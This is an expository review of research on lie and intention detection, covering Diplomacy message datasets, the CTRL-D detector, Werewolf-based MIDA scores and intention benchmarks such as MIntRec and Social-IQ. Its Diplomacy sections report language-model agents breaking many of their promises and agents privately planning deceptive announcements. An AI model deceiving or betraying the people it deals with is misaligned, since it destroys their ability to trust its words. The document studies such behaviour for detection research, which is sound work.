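*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 17,289 private messages from 12 games of the board game Diplomacy. Players marked each message they sent as truthful or a lie, and the recipients marked whether they believed it. The dataset therefore identifies which messages were lies, whereas a game show reveals only whether a player's story was true, not which of her answers were lies. Only about 5% of the messages are lies, so accuracy would be misleading and researchers mostly report F1 scores.

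### A promise about the Black Sea

Each of the seven players controls the armies and fleets of a European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player needs 18 to win. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can move, stay put or support another unit, and an attack on a defended territory fails without support. Players therefore need allies, but no rule makes them keep their promises.

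The dataset's web page includes a conversation between Russia and Turkey. In spring 1901, Russia proposed an alliance. Turkey liked the idea and suggested that both stay out of the Black Sea, which lies between them, and Russia agreed. Russia marked both of its messages as lies. Turkey believed them and marked its own reply as truthful. By autumn 1902, Russia had a fleet in the Black Sea, and Turkey asked it to leave. In autumn 1905, when Turkey had no supply centers left, Russia apologised for "stabbing" Turkey, the players' word for betraying someone.

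An actual lie is a message that its sender marked as a lie, and a suspected lie is one that its recipient marked as a lie. The two marks give four combinations. The table's first two examples come from the Black Sea conversation, and the other two are invented.

| Sender's mark | Recipient's mark | Example | Messages in 24 later games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | Turkey sincerely accepts the alliance, and Russia believes it | 2,074 |
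| Lie | Truth | Russia's false offer fools Turkey | 40 |
| Truth | Lie | Turkey is sincere, but Russia expects a trick | 157 |
| Lie | Lie | Turkey sees through Russia's offer | 5 |

The counts are calculated from figures in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which reports on 24 games. In each game, two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy-playing AI, and marked their messages in a similar way. The table covers messages between people and counts any message without a lie mark as truthful or believed.

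These recipients were poor lie detectors. They suspected 162 messages but caught only 5 of the 45 lies, while picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three. Their F1 for lies was about 5%, and their macro-F1 was about 50%, roughly the same as for always answering "truthful". However, the turns lasted only ten minutes, and the players were also trying to work out who was a bot.

Suspicion also depended on who the players thought they were talking to. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages but 7.1% of those from people. Yet software that compared promises with moves found broken promises in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. A model trained to predict suspected lies might therefore learn only whom people distrust, as might one trained on the MU3D labels based on viewers' votes.

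### What the sender knows

Only the sender knows whether she meant what she wrote. She marks the message when she sends it, before anyone knows how the turn will end, so she can mark it truthful if she believes it, even if it later proves false. Someone reading the conversation afterwards would have to guess what she believed. In the review by Loconte and colleagues, 75 of 289 reports on detecting lies in text relied on such guesses, using labels inferred, for example, from the impressions of crowd workers or experts.

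Senders also mark each message separately, so the marks can show a player mixing truth with lies in one conversation. Russia marked its offer of an alliance as a lie, but marked a later remark that it was worried about Germany as truthful. A label based on Russia's eventual betrayal would probably have applied to both messages.

Nobody can check the marks, however, and a busy player may click the wrong one. Because lies are so rare, even a low error rate matters. If players wrongly marked 1% of their honest messages as lies, those roughly 165 messages would make up about a fifth of all the marked lies in the dataset, and a perfect detector would appear to miss them. If players forgot to mark some lies, a detector that found them would be scored as wrongly flagging honest messages.

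Many messages are also too vague or too mixed for a single mark. In its opening message, Russia greets Turkey, proposes an alliance and asks for Turkey's views on the board. Only the proposal can be a lie, but the mark covers the whole message. In another conversation, Italy asks Germany whether they are still friends and adds that it believes all its messages so far have been truthful. Italy marked this as a lie, but the mark doesn't show whether the lie was about the friendship or the earlier messages.

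Plans can also change after a message is sent. In spring 1903, Russia promised to take its fleet out of the Black Sea that turn and said it had moved an army into Armenia, on Turkey's border, to help against Italy. It marked the message as truthful. Given what happened to Turkey, Russia may have marked the message carelessly, or it may have meant what it said and seen an opportunity later.

The instructions asked players to mark lies, not misleading truths. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top players deceive others without writing anything untrue. Wongkamjan's team let players in its own games mark anything that felt deceptive, including hedging about an alliance, so the marks in the two datasets don't mean quite the same thing.

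### How well models find the lies

Peskov and colleagues trained several models on the marked messages. One that also used the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players predicted lies nearly as well as the recipients did. These additions probably help because a promise of support reads much the same whether or not it is sincere. The earlier messages show whether the promise fits what the sender has said before, and the balance of power gives a rough idea of who could gain from a betrayal.

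In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a model of this kind with Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and with their own system, CTRL-D. They tested Llama and CTRL-D on 1,000 messages, about 80 of them lies. The macro-F1 scores in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Precision for lies | Recall for lies | F1 for lies | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
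| Always "truthful" | – | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Always "lie" | 8% | 100% | 15% | 7% |
| Peskov and colleagues' model with context and power | 26% | 17% | 21% | – |
| Llama, asked for a verdict | 10% | 55% | 16% | 43% |
| Llama, comparing promised and predicted orders | 15% | 6% | 9% | 52% |
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% | 38% | 67% |

Llama did little better than guessing. It labeled 45.5% of the messages as lies, and its F1 for lies was barely higher than it would have been from labeling every message a lie. Its hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.26, close to the average for people judging whether strangers are lying.

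The prompt may have contributed to the errors. It included the orders that Cicero expected the sender to give, and Llama tended to treat any difference between those orders and the message as a sign of lying. But a player usually has several reasonable moves, and Cicero's prediction is only one of them.

*PU-Lie* (2025) uses a classifier that learns from the marked lies but treats the remaining messages as a mixture of truths and unmarked lies. It reached a macro-F1 of 60%, clearly better than always answering "truthful". The paper's description of the data reverses the labels, saying that "true" stands for a lie when it stands for a truthful message. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the paper correctly describes lies as the rare class.

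### Offers that are too good to be true

CTRL-D looks for proposals that would give the sender a reason to betray the recipient. It first translates a message into the orders each player is supposed to give. It then uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well a player will do in the rest of the game, given the current board and both players' orders.

Suppose Russia proposes a joint plan to Turkey. Let p be the orders that Russia wants from Turkey and q the orders that Russia promises in return. Turkey's own plan without the proposal is a, and Russia's orders if it betrays Turkey are b. With u as the estimated reward for each player, CTRL-D calculates three values:

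Bait = u(Turkey; p, q) − u(Turkey; a, q)

Switch = u(Turkey; p, q) − u(Turkey; p, b)

Edge = u(Russia; p, b) − u(Russia; a, b)

Bait is what Turkey gains by accepting if Russia keeps its word. Switch is what Turkey loses by accepting if Russia betrays it. Edge is what Russia gains from Turkey's cooperation when Russia plans a betrayal. A small neural network combines the three values with a numerical representation of the message's wording and classifies the message as a lie or not.

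The system flagged 20 messages as lies, and 19 of them were, a precision of 95% (95% interval: 76% to 99%). It missed the other 61 of the 80 lies. Of those, 41 contained no proposal that the software could turn into orders. When people corrected the translations of the remaining 20, the share of lies caught rose from 24% to 30%.

CTRL-D flagged only one honest message, in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre and asked for a promise in return. Germany could have gained by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. The approach is limited because it detects motives for lying, which people don't always act on.

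It is also unclear how much the three values contribute, because CTRL-D trained on more than 1,800 marked messages while Llama had only a prompt. A fairer test would train the same network on the messages' wording alone and measure how much worse it does.

### Checking promises against moves

Most Diplomacy games have no marks from the players, but they do have a complete record of the orders. In the 2024 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore counted a commitment as broken if the promised action was missing from the sender's final orders:

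BC = 1 if the promised action is not among the final orders, and 0 otherwise

A player's orders show whether she kept her promise, while the sender's mark shows whether she meant it. Germany might sincerely promise England to move a fleet to Sweden, then send it to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. The 2024 paper counts this as deception because England may rely on the promise. But the promise wasn't a lie when Germany made it, and Germany's silence is deceptive only if Germany wanted England to go on believing it. A player may also lie by promising support she doesn't intend to give, then decide that giving it suits her, so that her orders match her promise.

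Finding the broken promises is difficult. When the researchers checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, their software found 71% of the broken commitments, but only 51% of its flags were correct. It compared orders only with the most recent message, so it missed agreements that players reached over a longer conversation.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to test CTRL-D on a much larger collection of games without lie marks. Reviewers read the messages and final orders and agreed with 73% of the system's accusations. Here, "deceptive" meant that the sender's orders contradicted her commitment, whatever she had intended when making it, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 95%.

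Many lies have nothing to do with orders. The researchers' keyword search found a word such as "move", "support" or "attack" in only 286 of the 842 lies in the original 12 games. In an example from *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), France tells England that Germany wanted France to attack England. A language model's commentary labels this a lie and attributes the wish to attack to France. France's later orders couldn't show what Germany had said. England replied that Germany had been urging it to deal with France, which if anything makes France's story more plausible.

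### When language models make the promises

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play Diplomacy themselves. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises made by the model playing France, and another compared them with France's next orders. Across eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. These figures can't be compared with the 1.5% for people, because that is a share of all messages, including those without a promise.

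The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another unit or join an attack, but only 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understood the strategic disadvantage of keeping each kind of promise. A simpler explanation is that a player can often stay neutral by doing nothing, while supporting an ally takes a correctly written order. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone, so some of the broken promises may have been failed attempts to help.

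The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Three copies of GPT-4o, run with different amounts of randomness, agreed on 84% of 50 messages, but copies of the same model could easily make the same mistakes.

A record of what a player planned before making a promise would help separate lies from changes of plan. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses such records in simpler games than Diplomacy. Each AI agent writes a private plan, then announces what it will do, then acts. An announcement that differs from the plan counts as deception, and an action that differs from the announcement counts as a broken commitment. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned more than 90% of their broken commitments in private, so comparing words with actions would have been a fairly good test of sincerity there. In Diplomacy, long negotiations give players more reasons to change their minds.

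Plans recorded before negotiation also help show whether one player persuaded another. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes a case in which Turkey urges Russia to attack Moscow and Warsaw, and treats Russia's matching orders as proof of persuasion. But Russia had asked for support for a move to Moscow during the same negotiations, so it may have wanted to attack anyway. In the 2024 games, people entered their intended orders before negotiating, and an order counted as evidence of persuasion only if it was not in that plan.

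## Werewolf games with a label for every statement

Outsiders can check many statements in Werewolf, unlike a Diplomacy player's marks, because secret cards determine much of what each player knows. Anyone who sees the cards can work out which statements contradict the speaker's knowledge. Kang and colleagues labelled the 2,360 utterances in MIDA this way.

### One night and one vote

The recordings show One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game. Each player secretly looks at a card that gives her a role, and three spare cards lie in the middle of the table. Everyone then closes their eyes for the "night", and an announcer calls on some of the roles in a fixed order. The werewolves open their eyes to identify each other. The Seer may look at another player's card or two of the spare cards. The Robber may swap cards with someone and look at her new card, and the Troublemaker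 may swap two other players' cards without looking at them.

The players then open their eyes, talk for a few minutes and vote by pointing at someone. The village team wins if the vote eliminates at least one werewolf, and the werewolves win if they all survive. A player's team depends on the card they hold at the end, so the Robber's victim can change sides without knowing it. Villagers sometimes lie too, for example by claiming to be the Seer, so a lie doesn't prove that the speaker is a werewolf.

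The recordings come from *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which collected 191 of these games to study persuasion. Forty games come from Ego4D, a large collection of mostly first-person video, and 151 come from YouTube. The Ego4D games use footage from a separate camera that shows the whole group. Annotators watched each game and noted every player's starting card, final card and vote. MIDA uses 819 utterances from the Ego4D games and 1,541 from the YouTube games.

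### From cards to labels

The first and last cards don't reveal everything that happened at night. When the Seer looks at a card, for example, no card moves. Kang and colleagues therefore recorded every night action and its target by hand. They then gave the actions, roles, votes and transcript to Gemini 2.5 Pro, together with a rulebook. The model reconstructed the night and labelled each utterance according to what the speaker knew when she said it. If K is the speaker's private knowledge and φ is her statement, the label is:

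- TRUE if K implies φ
- FALSE if K implies that φ is false
- NEUTRAL in all other cases

In an invented game with four players, Ana gets the Werewolf card, Ben the Seer, Chloe the Robber and Dev a Villager. During the night, Ben looks at Ana's card. Chloe then swaps cards with Ana and sees that she is now the werewolf. Ana has the Robber card but still thinks she is a werewolf.

| Statement | Label | Reason |
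|---|---|---|
| Ben: "I looked at Ana's card, and she's a werewolf." | TRUE | He saw the card, although Ana no longer has it |
| Ana: "I'm the Robber." | FALSE | She thinks she is lying, although she does hold the Robber card |
| Chloe: "I started as the Robber." | TRUE | It is accurate, although she leaves out that she is now the werewolf |
| Chloe: "I swapped with Dev, so I'm a villager." | FALSE | She knows she swapped with Ana |
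| Dev: "Chloe must be the werewolf." | NEUTRAL | He is right, but he is guessing |
| Chloe: "I think Ana is the werewolf." | NEUTRAL | The rulebook treats all opinions as impossible to check |

Ben's honest mistake and Ana's lie that happened to be true both get the right label, although labels based only on the final cards would be wrong in both cases.

Without the written rules, the formula would give different labels. Ana knows that someone may have moved her card during the night, so she can't strictly rule out that she is now the Robber, and the formula would make her claim NEUTRAL. The written rules instead treat the last thing a player saw as what she knows, which is usually close to what she believes. This assumes that she understood the game and remembers the night correctly, which is less certain in the Ego4D games, where most players were beginners.

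The rule about opinions is harder to defend. Chloe knows that Ana isn't the werewolf, so she is lying about her own opinion when she says she thinks Ana is, yet her statement is labeled NEUTRAL. The rulebook gives the same label to a similar example, in which a werewolf protects her partner by saying she doesn't think he is one. The NEUTRAL class therefore contains some lies along with all the questions, jokes and guesses, and a model that recognized Chloe's lie and answered FALSE would lose a point. Misleading truths, such as Chloe's remark about how she started, count as TRUE. So although Kang and colleagues call the task deception assessment, the FALSE label covers only lies about facts of the game.

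### How reliable the labels are

People checked the labels for a fifth of the Ego4D utterances, roughly 164, and agreed with 96.6% of them, which leaves about five or six errors. But a typical utterance is a question or a remark like "Okay, good point", which is easy to label NEUTRAL. The TRUE and FALSE labels on factual statements matter most.

The paper doesn't give a separate error rate for factual statements, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Kang and colleagues scored two models on the checked utterances before and after the corrections. The scores are consistent with 45 factual statements before and 43 after. GPT-4o-mini got 10 of these right before and 11 after, although its answers hadn't changed, so the checkers must have changed at least three of the 45 labels and at most about six. The error rate for factual statements was therefore between 7% and 13%, or two to four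 times the overall rate. Errors on this scale would matter for a very good model, but they can't explain most models' low scores.

The true error rate may be higher, because the checkers revised Gemini's labels and may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues reported only 87.8% agreement on a smaller sample. That figure is consistent with agreement on 36 of 41 utterances, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 95%, so chance could explain some of the difference. Neither paper reports a separate check of the YouTube labels, although about three-quarters of the factual statements come from YouTube.

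Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the 12 models tested, though as a test-taker it saw the conversation but not the cards. It could still have an advantage, for instance if it separates opinions from factual claims the same way in both roles, but the results show little sign of one. GPT-4o scored higher on both parts of the benchmark.

*QUACK* (2026) has AI agents play a social deduction game in software that logs everything they do, so events don't have to be reconstructed. It checks each claim an agent makes against the log. A contradiction doesn't prove that the agent lied, because it may have lost track of where it was. *QUACK* puts such errors in a separate category called spatial hallucinations.

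### Scores for 12 models

Kang and colleagues gave the models the rules and the conversation so far, but not the roles or night actions. The table shows three scores, all percentages, for each part of the benchmark. "Factual" is the share of factual statements that the model labelled correctly, which the paper calls binary accuracy. Answering NEUTRAL to one of these statements counted as wrong. The constant-answer scores at the bottom are calculated from the paper's figures, and those for YouTube are approximate.

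| Model | Ego4D: factual | F1 for lies | Macro-F1 | YouTube: factual | F1 for lies | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 29.9 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 41.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 9.1 | 44.5 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.2 | 4.1 | 36.5 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.2 | 6.1 | 38.1 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0 | 19.2 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 49.4 |
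| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.7 | 5.9 | 35.2 | 4.4 | 12.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 45.2 | 16.2 | 35.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 34.7 | 10.7 | 43.8 | 35.2 | 33.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 51.2 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.8 | 12.7 | 42.6 | 14.4 | 19.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 56.7 | 7.4 | 32.4 | 42.5 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
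| Always NEUTRAL | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Always TRUE | 80 | 0 | 7 | 53 | 0 | 8 |

In the Ego4D part, 692 of the 819 utterances (84.5%) are NEUTRAL and 127 are factual. This split follows from the scores for factual statements, which are all multiples of 1/127, and it matches the accuracy the paper gives for always answering NEUTRAL. The models' other scores fit a split of the factual statements into 101 true statements and 26 lies. In the YouTube part, about 73% of the utterances are NEUTRAL, and slightly more than half of the factual statements are true.

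No model labelled as many factual statements correctly as it would have by always answering TRUE. Llama 3 came closest on Ego4D, with 68.5% correct, where that strategy would have scored 80%. It did this largely by answering TRUE too often. Its scores imply that it gave that label to about half of all utterances, including many questions and guesses, and it detected no lies.

GPT-4o has the best macro-F1 on both parts, but a simple rule that never detects a lie would nearly match its 51.2% on Ego4D. The rule answers TRUE whenever a player states her own role and NEUTRAL to everything else. The annotators found 53 statements of a player's own role in the Ego4D part, of which 41 were true, 10 were lies and two were NEUTRAL. The rule would therefore have a macro-F1 of about 49%, higher than 11 of the 12 models.

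The YouTube games are a better test because their more experienced players lied in 51.6% of the statements about their own roles, so a rule that assumes they are telling the truth would often be wrong. The Ego4D scores are also uncertain because that part contains only 26 lies. These come from about as much conversation as six or seven games contain, so a few players may have told most of them.

### Accuracy figures that don't add up

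Kang and colleagues also report overall accuracy, but their figures for Ego4D are too low to be consistent with their other scores. GPT-4o has an F1 of 92.4% for the NEUTRAL class, which requires labelling at least 594 of the 692 neutral utterances correctly. Adding its 35 correct answers on factual statements gives an accuracy of at least 76.8%, yet the paper reports 74.0%. GPT-4o's precision and recall point to an accuracy of about 84%, roughly what a model would score by always answering NEUTRAL.

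All 12 Ego4D accuracies have this problem. An average over games or types of statement might explain it, but the paper doesn't describe one. The macro-F1 scores are more trustworthy, since they match the average of the separate F1 scores for every model except Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL's three F1 scores average 47.3%, not the reported 48.8%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

### Too cautious, or unable to tell?

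A model can get a factual statement wrong by answering NEUTRAL or by confusing a truth with a lie. The table shows estimates of how often six models made each error on the 127 factual statements in the Ego4D part, calculated from the paper's precision, recall and F1 scores. The counts may be off by one or two.

| Model | Answered NEUTRAL | TRUE or FALSE, correct | TRUE or FALSE, wrong | Lies caught (of 26) |
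|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68 | 35 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41 | 50 | 36 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 33 | 18 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 103 | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 114 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17 | 87 | 23 | 0 |

The models' caution explains most of the lowest scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered NEUTRAL to about 90% of the factual statements, and GPT-5 mini to about 80%. In the earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues listed this caution first among the models' failures. They attributed it to alignment, the training meant to make models safe and helpful, but didn't test that explanation.

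The prompt's wording may be part of the cause. The model must answer NEUTRAL when the truth of a statement "cannot be determined based on the speaker's known information". A player who says "I'm a villager" has seen her card, so NEUTRAL is the wrong answer. But the model isn't shown the card and has no option for "I can't tell", so NEUTRAL may look like the honest choice. Asking first whether the speaker could know the truth, and then how likely she is to be lying, would separate the speaker's ignorance from the model's uncertainty.

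Less caution wouldn't have solved the problem. When GPT-4o answered TRUE or FALSE to a factual statement, it was right about 59% of the time, and Gemini about 65%. Always answering TRUE would have been right 80% of the time. GPT-4o answered FALSE about 41 times in the whole Ego4D part, and 10 of those answers (24%) were correct, barely more than the 20% expected from answering FALSE to factual statements at random.

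### What the conversation adds

Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the Ego4D part with and without the earlier conversation. The model correctly labelled 39.4% of factual statements (50) with the conversation and 13.4% (17) without it. They conclude that judging deception requires reasoning about the whole conversation.

The large drop came entirely from true statements. With the conversation, GPT-4o-mini recognised about 47 truths and 3 lies. Its recall without the conversation implies that it recognised at most 13 truths and at least 4 lies. So the conversation made the model much more likely to answer TRUE but didn't help it catch lies. The conversation may have made some honest claims more credible, for example when two players' accounts of the night agreed. It may also just have made the model less likely to answer NEUTRAL.

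A written record of the conversation helped only slightly. Kang and colleagues had the model keep a "memory board" that listed what each player had claimed, seen and done, and update it after every statement. GPT-4o-mini then labelled 53 factual statements correctly instead of 50, and Qwen2.5-VL 46 instead of 43. These gains are too small to rule out chance, though both models' macro-F1 also rose.

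### What the video adds

MIDA is meant to test whether models can use faces, gestures and voices as well as words. But the main results for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL are identical to the ones the paper elsewhere labels text-only, and Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 can't process images. At least five of the 12 main results therefore come from transcripts alone and don't measure how well the models read faces.

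In a separate test, adding one video frame per utterance raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 on Ego4D from 44.5% to 47.0%. Kang and colleagues say this confirms that judging deception requires visual cues. But the model labelled 50 factual statements correctly with no frames, 49 with one and 45 with three. The macro-F1 gain probably came mostly from neutral utterances. On the 543 YouTube utterances in the earlier version of the benchmark, adding one frame lowered the share of factual statements labelled correctly from 37.4% to 29.3%.

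Kang and colleagues also tried images of the speaker's face and body and measurements of her voice. When GPT-4o-mini received all of these together, it labelled only 15% of the factual statements correctly, less than with text alone. Asking it to describe the face, body or voice before answering gave 32% to 38%, still below its text-only score. In strategic deception games, *MISID* (2026) found that video models relied too much on the transcript and invented visual details to match it.

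The frames may contain few useful cues. Lai and colleagues report an average utterance length of about two seconds, so a model gets one to three still images of the speaker. A real cue, such as a pause before answering or a glance at another player, could easily fall between the frames. Lai and colleagues gave their classifiers 32 frames per utterance, which improved recognition of persuasive strategies by 0.2 to 2.2 points. They suggest that gestures such as pointing explain the improvement. These gestures can help identify an accusation, but they don't show whether the accuser believes it.

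### Persuasive strategies

MIDA's other task is to recognise the six persuasive strategies. Three people labelled the strategies for Lai and colleagues, after practising together until they agreed reasonably well. On Ego4D, the six closed models had average F1 scores of 54% to 59%, while the best of Lai and colleagues' small trained networks reached 61%.

Questions and statements about one's own role were easy to recognise. Defence was the hardest strategy to recognise, with F1 scores of 22% to 37% for the closed models. Annotators also agreed on it least in the Ego4D games, so some of the errors may reflect unclear labels. Removing the earlier conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.9% to 56.3%, presumably because a question or an accusation is usually recognisable from its own words.

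Recognising the strategy behind a statement does not reveal the speaker's goal. A villager may accuse someone to find the werewolf, and a werewolf may do it to divert suspicion, but both statements get the label "accusation". The strategies also predict votes poorly. When Lai and colleagues tried to predict who would vote for whom from the voter's starting role and both players' mix of strategies, the area under the ROC curve was 54.7%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

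### Is a theory of mind missing?

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models lack a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. The task does require this ability. To detect Ana's lie in the invented game, a listener has to consider what she saw at night, what she thinks her card is and what she gains by claiming another role. A model that didn't track these things would make errors like those in the results.

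But a capable reader with too little evidence would do the same. A villager and a werewolf can both say "I'm a villager" in the same tone, and if nobody has contradicted them yet, the transcript gives no reason to trust one more than the other. The models are given only what players have said up to that point, so they can't use a later contradiction that exposes the lie. The labels are based on the cards and night actions, so they can be right even when no listener at the table could have known the answer.

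A human score would help to decide between these explanations, but Kang and colleagues don't report one. The people who checked the labels had the answer key, so their judgments don't provide one. If people who read the same transcripts also did worse than always answering TRUE, the models' scores would be weak evidence about theory of mind. A more direct test would use only statements that conflict with something another player has already said, where working out who knows what should help.

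The small benefit of the memory board also counts slightly against the theory-of-mind explanation. If the main problem were that models lose track of what each player knows, writing it down should have helped more. But the same model wrote the board, so the board may contain its misunderstandings.

Stronger models might do better, particularly on statements that conflict with earlier claims. The tests of closed models ran from August 2025 to January 2026 and included only the two smaller versions of GPT-5. All six open models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small even by 2025 standards.

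## Intentions in television scenes and simulated homes

In Werewolf, the cards show what a player knew when she accused someone, but not what she hoped to achieve. Other benchmarks directly test whether models can infer people's aims, mostly in scenes where people aren't necessarily lying. For some of these benchmarks, annotators choose an intention from a fixed list or write questions and answers about a video. For others, the labels come from a simulator that gives each character a goal before the scene begins.

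### Choosing an intention from a list

For *MIntRec* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), five students labelled clips from *Superstore*, an American sitcom about shop workers, choosing from 20 intentions. Eleven express an emotion or attitude, such as complaining, thanking or joking, and nine pursue a practical goal, such as advising, asking for help or stopping someone. *MIntRec* includes only the 2,224 clips for which at least three of the five students chose the same intention. The average clip lasts 2.4 seconds and contains seven words.

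Words alone can suggest the wrong intention. In one clip, the speaker seems to be complaining about someone, but her cheerful face and voice show that she is joking. The table compares a text-only classifier, the best of three systems that also use video and sound, and human performance. The scores are F1 percentages, except in the last row.

| Intention | Words only | Words, video and sound | People |
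|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Thank | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Complain | 64 | 68 | 80 |
| Joke | 27 | 39 | 72 |
| Taunt | 16 | 26 | 66 |
| All 20 (accuracy) | 70.9 | 72.7 | 85.5 |

Adding video and sound raised overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, or about eight of the 445 test clips. They helped most with jokes and taunts, but people were still far better at both. Some of that advantage may come from understanding the words better, which can't be ruled out because there is no score for people who only read them.

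The human score of 85.5% comes from two people who first studied the labelled training clips. Their task was also easier because the voting rule had already removed the clips that the students disagreed about most.

### When nothing on the list fits

Much of conversation doesn't clearly fit a list of 20 intentions, so *MIntRec2.0* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds ten more, including inviting, refusing and explaining. It also adds an out-of-scope label for everything else, including plain statements of fact and intentions missing from the list. The dataset has 15,040 utterances from *Superstore*, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, 38% of which are out of scope.

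Three annotators labelled each utterance, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same label. Average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69.

To detect out-of-scope utterances, the trained systems give each of the 30 intentions a probability, pₖ, and compare it with a threshold for that intention:

δₖ = max(0.5, 1 − σₖ)

Here σₖ measures how far the probabilities for training examples of intention k tend to fall below 1. If σₖ is 0.2 for inviting, the threshold is 0.8. An utterance that gets 0.7 for inviting and misses the threshold for every other intention counts as out of scope, so the method treats a half-hearted invitation the same way as an intention that isn't on the list.

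The table gives the main results for all utterances. The first row is based on the assumption that 38% of the test utterances are out of scope, the same share as in the full dataset.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|
| Always "out of scope" | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 27.7% | 21.2% |
| ChatGPT, 10 example dialogues | 29.7% | 27.9% |
| Trained system, words only | 55.6% | 61.5% |
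| Trained system, words, video and sound | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| People, 10 example dialogues | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| People, 100 example dialogues | 71.9% | 75.4% |

A version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier scored lower than it would have by always answering "out of scope". Zhang and colleagues take the gap between ChatGPT and people as a sign that AI struggles to understand intentions. ChatGPT was given only the words, but that can't explain most of the gap, because a much smaller language model trained on the words alone scored 55.6%.

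Another possible explanation, based on the human scores, is that ChatGPT understood many of the lines but didn't know which label the annotators would choose. People scored more than 11 points higher with 100 example dialogues than with ten. They could presumably follow a sitcom equally well either way, so they probably learned how the annotators used the labels, for example how they distinguished "inform" from "explain".

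A majority vote among annotators shows how viewers commonly read a line. For a sitcom, that reading is usually close to correct, because a character has no intentions beyond those in the script, and the writers and actors want the audience to understand them. A real shop worker who wants her manager's job has no wish to make her intentions clear, so films are limited as evidence of how people conceal theirs. Annotators who judge a scene on its own will also miss a motive that the script reveals in a later episode.

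Few of the labels describe hidden intent. Someone who says thank you, for example, usually wants the listener to recognize the gratitude. *MISID*, which asks models to explain hidden intentions in their own words, classifies both MIntRec datasets as tests of explicit intent.

### Wrong answers that give themselves away

Questions written about a video can cover more specific intentions than a list can. *Social-IQ* (Zadeh et al., 2019) has 7,500 questions about 1,250 videos of social situations, with 52,500 right and wrong answers. People answered 95% of the questions correctly. In the harder of the two usual versions of the test, a model picks the right answer from four options.

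This format only works if the wrong answers are plausible. Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, trained T5-small, a small language model, on the answer options without the questions or the videos. It picked the right answer every time. To find out how, they changed the options in the test questions:

| Change to the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Wrong answers replaced by wrong answers to other questions | 99.97% |
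| Right answer replaced by a right answer to another question | 100% |
| Wrong answers replaced by right answers to other questions | 25.03% |

In the third test, the option counted as right was an answer to a different question, but T5-small still chose it every time because it had learned to recognise how right answers were written. When all four options were right answers to some question, it did no better than chance.

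Social-IQ 2.0, a later version with mostly new questions, has the same problem to a lesser degree. T5-small scored 63% on it when given only the answer options, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Guo, Li and Haffari repaired both versions by using right answers to other questions as the wrong options. They call the repaired datasets unbiased, and T5-small scored only 28% on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0 from the options alone. But a right answer to one question often makes no sense as an answer to another. If the question is why a woman is crying, "He is her teacher" is easy to rule out without the video. T5-small scored 57% when it read the question and the options together as one text, so it could still use the question to rule out wrong options.

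On the repaired questions, adding video raised the score to 69%, and adding sound raised it to 74%. Adding the transcript, video and sound together lowered it to 38%, so the gains depend a good deal on how the model combines its inputs.

### Why did the man point?

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) designed *IntentQA* to contain questions that a model can answer only from context. For example, someone who points at a cup may want water if she is at a dinner table, or may want the cup washed if she is beside a sink full of dirty cups. The researchers selected 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of everyday life from the NExT-QA dataset, looking for similar actions with different purposes.

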